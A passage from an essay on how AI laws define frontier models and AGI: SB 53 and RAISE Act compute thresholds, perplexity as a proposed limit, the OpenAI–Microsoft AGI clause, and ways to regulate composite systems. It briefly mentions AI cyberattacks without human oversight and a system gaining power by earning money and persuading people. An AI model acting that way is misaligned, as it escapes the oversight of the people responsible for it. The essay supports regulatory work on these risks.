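SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it aims to prevent as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it covers include an AI carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This definition is close to a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, but it applies only to frontier models. Four small programs that together shut down a power grid could cause the same harm, and their developer would have no duties under the law.

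New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models distilled from frontier models, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This addressed a gap in how the EU counts training compute. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law doesn't add together the operations used to train separate models that work together.

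These thresholds may also miss some of the strongest single models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, those models aren't frontier models under SB 53, though they could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

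### Perplexity as a limit

A threshold based on capability would not become outdated when developers found cheaper ways to train models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

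Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Suppose a model gave four successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

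Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations. If a developer finds a better training method, the model may predict text better without extra computation, and its perplexity will reflect the improvement. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before they release the model.

Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity is mainly a score for base models, which are networks trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then teach a base model to use tools or check its work without making it better at predicting a newspaper article.

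Composite systems make this problem worse, because much of what they can do comes from outside the base model. The chess engine Stockfish doesn't assign probabilities to the next word of a text, so it has no perplexity on ordinary writing, and neither does a switchboard that includes it. An examiner could calculate a joint score if every component predicted text and the system combined their predictions, but few composites work like that.

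The examiner could instead score only the language model inside a composite. That score would stay the same if an engineer added tools, memory or specialists. For example, the Schema harness greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 but left the model's weights unchanged, so the model's perplexity on any text would have been the same.

A company that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its products by adding components. The limit would still have some use, because many of the best composites depend on a strong language model, and slower progress in base models would probably slow the composites too. But the companies would need another measure to know how capable the finished systems were.

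### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't exclude a composite that can work without much human direction. But it is difficult to decide what "most" means. Suppose AI outperformed people in jobs that accounted for 60% of all wages but only 40% of all hours worked. It would be AGI if examiners measured work by pay, but not if they measured it by hours.

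A great deal of money once depended on the definition of AGI. Under earlier agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check the result and who can revise it. The agreements did badly on who benefits and who certifies, because OpenAI stood to gain from the decision and its own board would make it.

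The two companies also had a financial definition. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a leaked document that treated a system as general if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, though press reports in December 2024 put the figure at $100 billion in profits. They observe that a revenue test would make Google's advertising software more general than a language model. A thousand narrow programs could also pass if they sold well, while a generally intelligent system would fail if its developer gave it away.

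In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again so that declaring AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

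The companies had replaced a disputed definition with dates. That works for dividing revenue, because both sides mainly need to know when the payments stop. Regulators can't use dates, since nobody knows in advance when a system will become dangerous.

### Compute, whole systems or dangerous capabilities?

Regulators who want to cover composites have three main options.

| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of applying it |
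|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation used to train all the components | Large models split into parts to stay under a limit | Small but dangerous programs; gains from a better harness | Low |
| Results of testing the deployed system | Abilities that come from tools, memory and combinations | Systems used only inside a company; combinations that users make later | High, and repeated after major changes |
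| A list of dangerous capabilities | Narrow systems that could cause great harm | Dangers that nobody listed | High, because it needs specialist testers |

Adding up the training computation for every component would settle the case of the ten specialists. It would also be fairly easy, because developers already make such estimates and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. But the total is a poor measure of danger. A company that put 100 harmless programs for chess, weather and similar tasks behind one menu would reach 10²⁶ operations if each had taken 10²⁴ to train. A small shop that added a leading chatbot to its website would be responsible for all of that model's training computation, unless the law exempted ordinary customers.

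Testing the deployed system avoids these mistakes and would show how much a harness had added. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model's weights and source code, and to the computers that run it. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It would need wider powers to examine composites made only of narrow models in the same way.

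The larger difficulty is that composites keep changing. If customers can switch ten components on or off, there are 1,023 possible systems with at least one component, and testing each for a day would take almost three years. A more practical rule would require new tests only when a firm replaces the orchestrator or adds a component that gives the system an important new ability, such as spending money or running code.

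Tests of deployed systems would still miss composites that a company uses only for its own research. They would also miss a patchwork AGI spread across many companies, because no single company would have deployed it.

A list of dangerous capabilities would let regulators act before AGI. As with the attack on the power grid, examiners would need to test the whole composite, not just its components. They would also need experts in fields such as biology and computer security, and safe ways to test dangerous skills. The list would be less useful against a system that gained power through ordinary work, such as earning money and persuading people, because each skill it used might not look alarming on its own.

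Regulators would do best to combine the three. Computation is a bad definition of general intelligence but an easy way to decide which developers to examine first. Those developers could then test their finished systems, with all the usual tools, for a list of dangerous capabilities. Composites made of small programs would still fall below the computation threshold, but the law could reach them by requiring tests from anyone who sells a system for a dangerous purpose, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, however little computation it took to train. That would cover the four-program attack system if a company sold it openly, but not if criminals built it for themselves.
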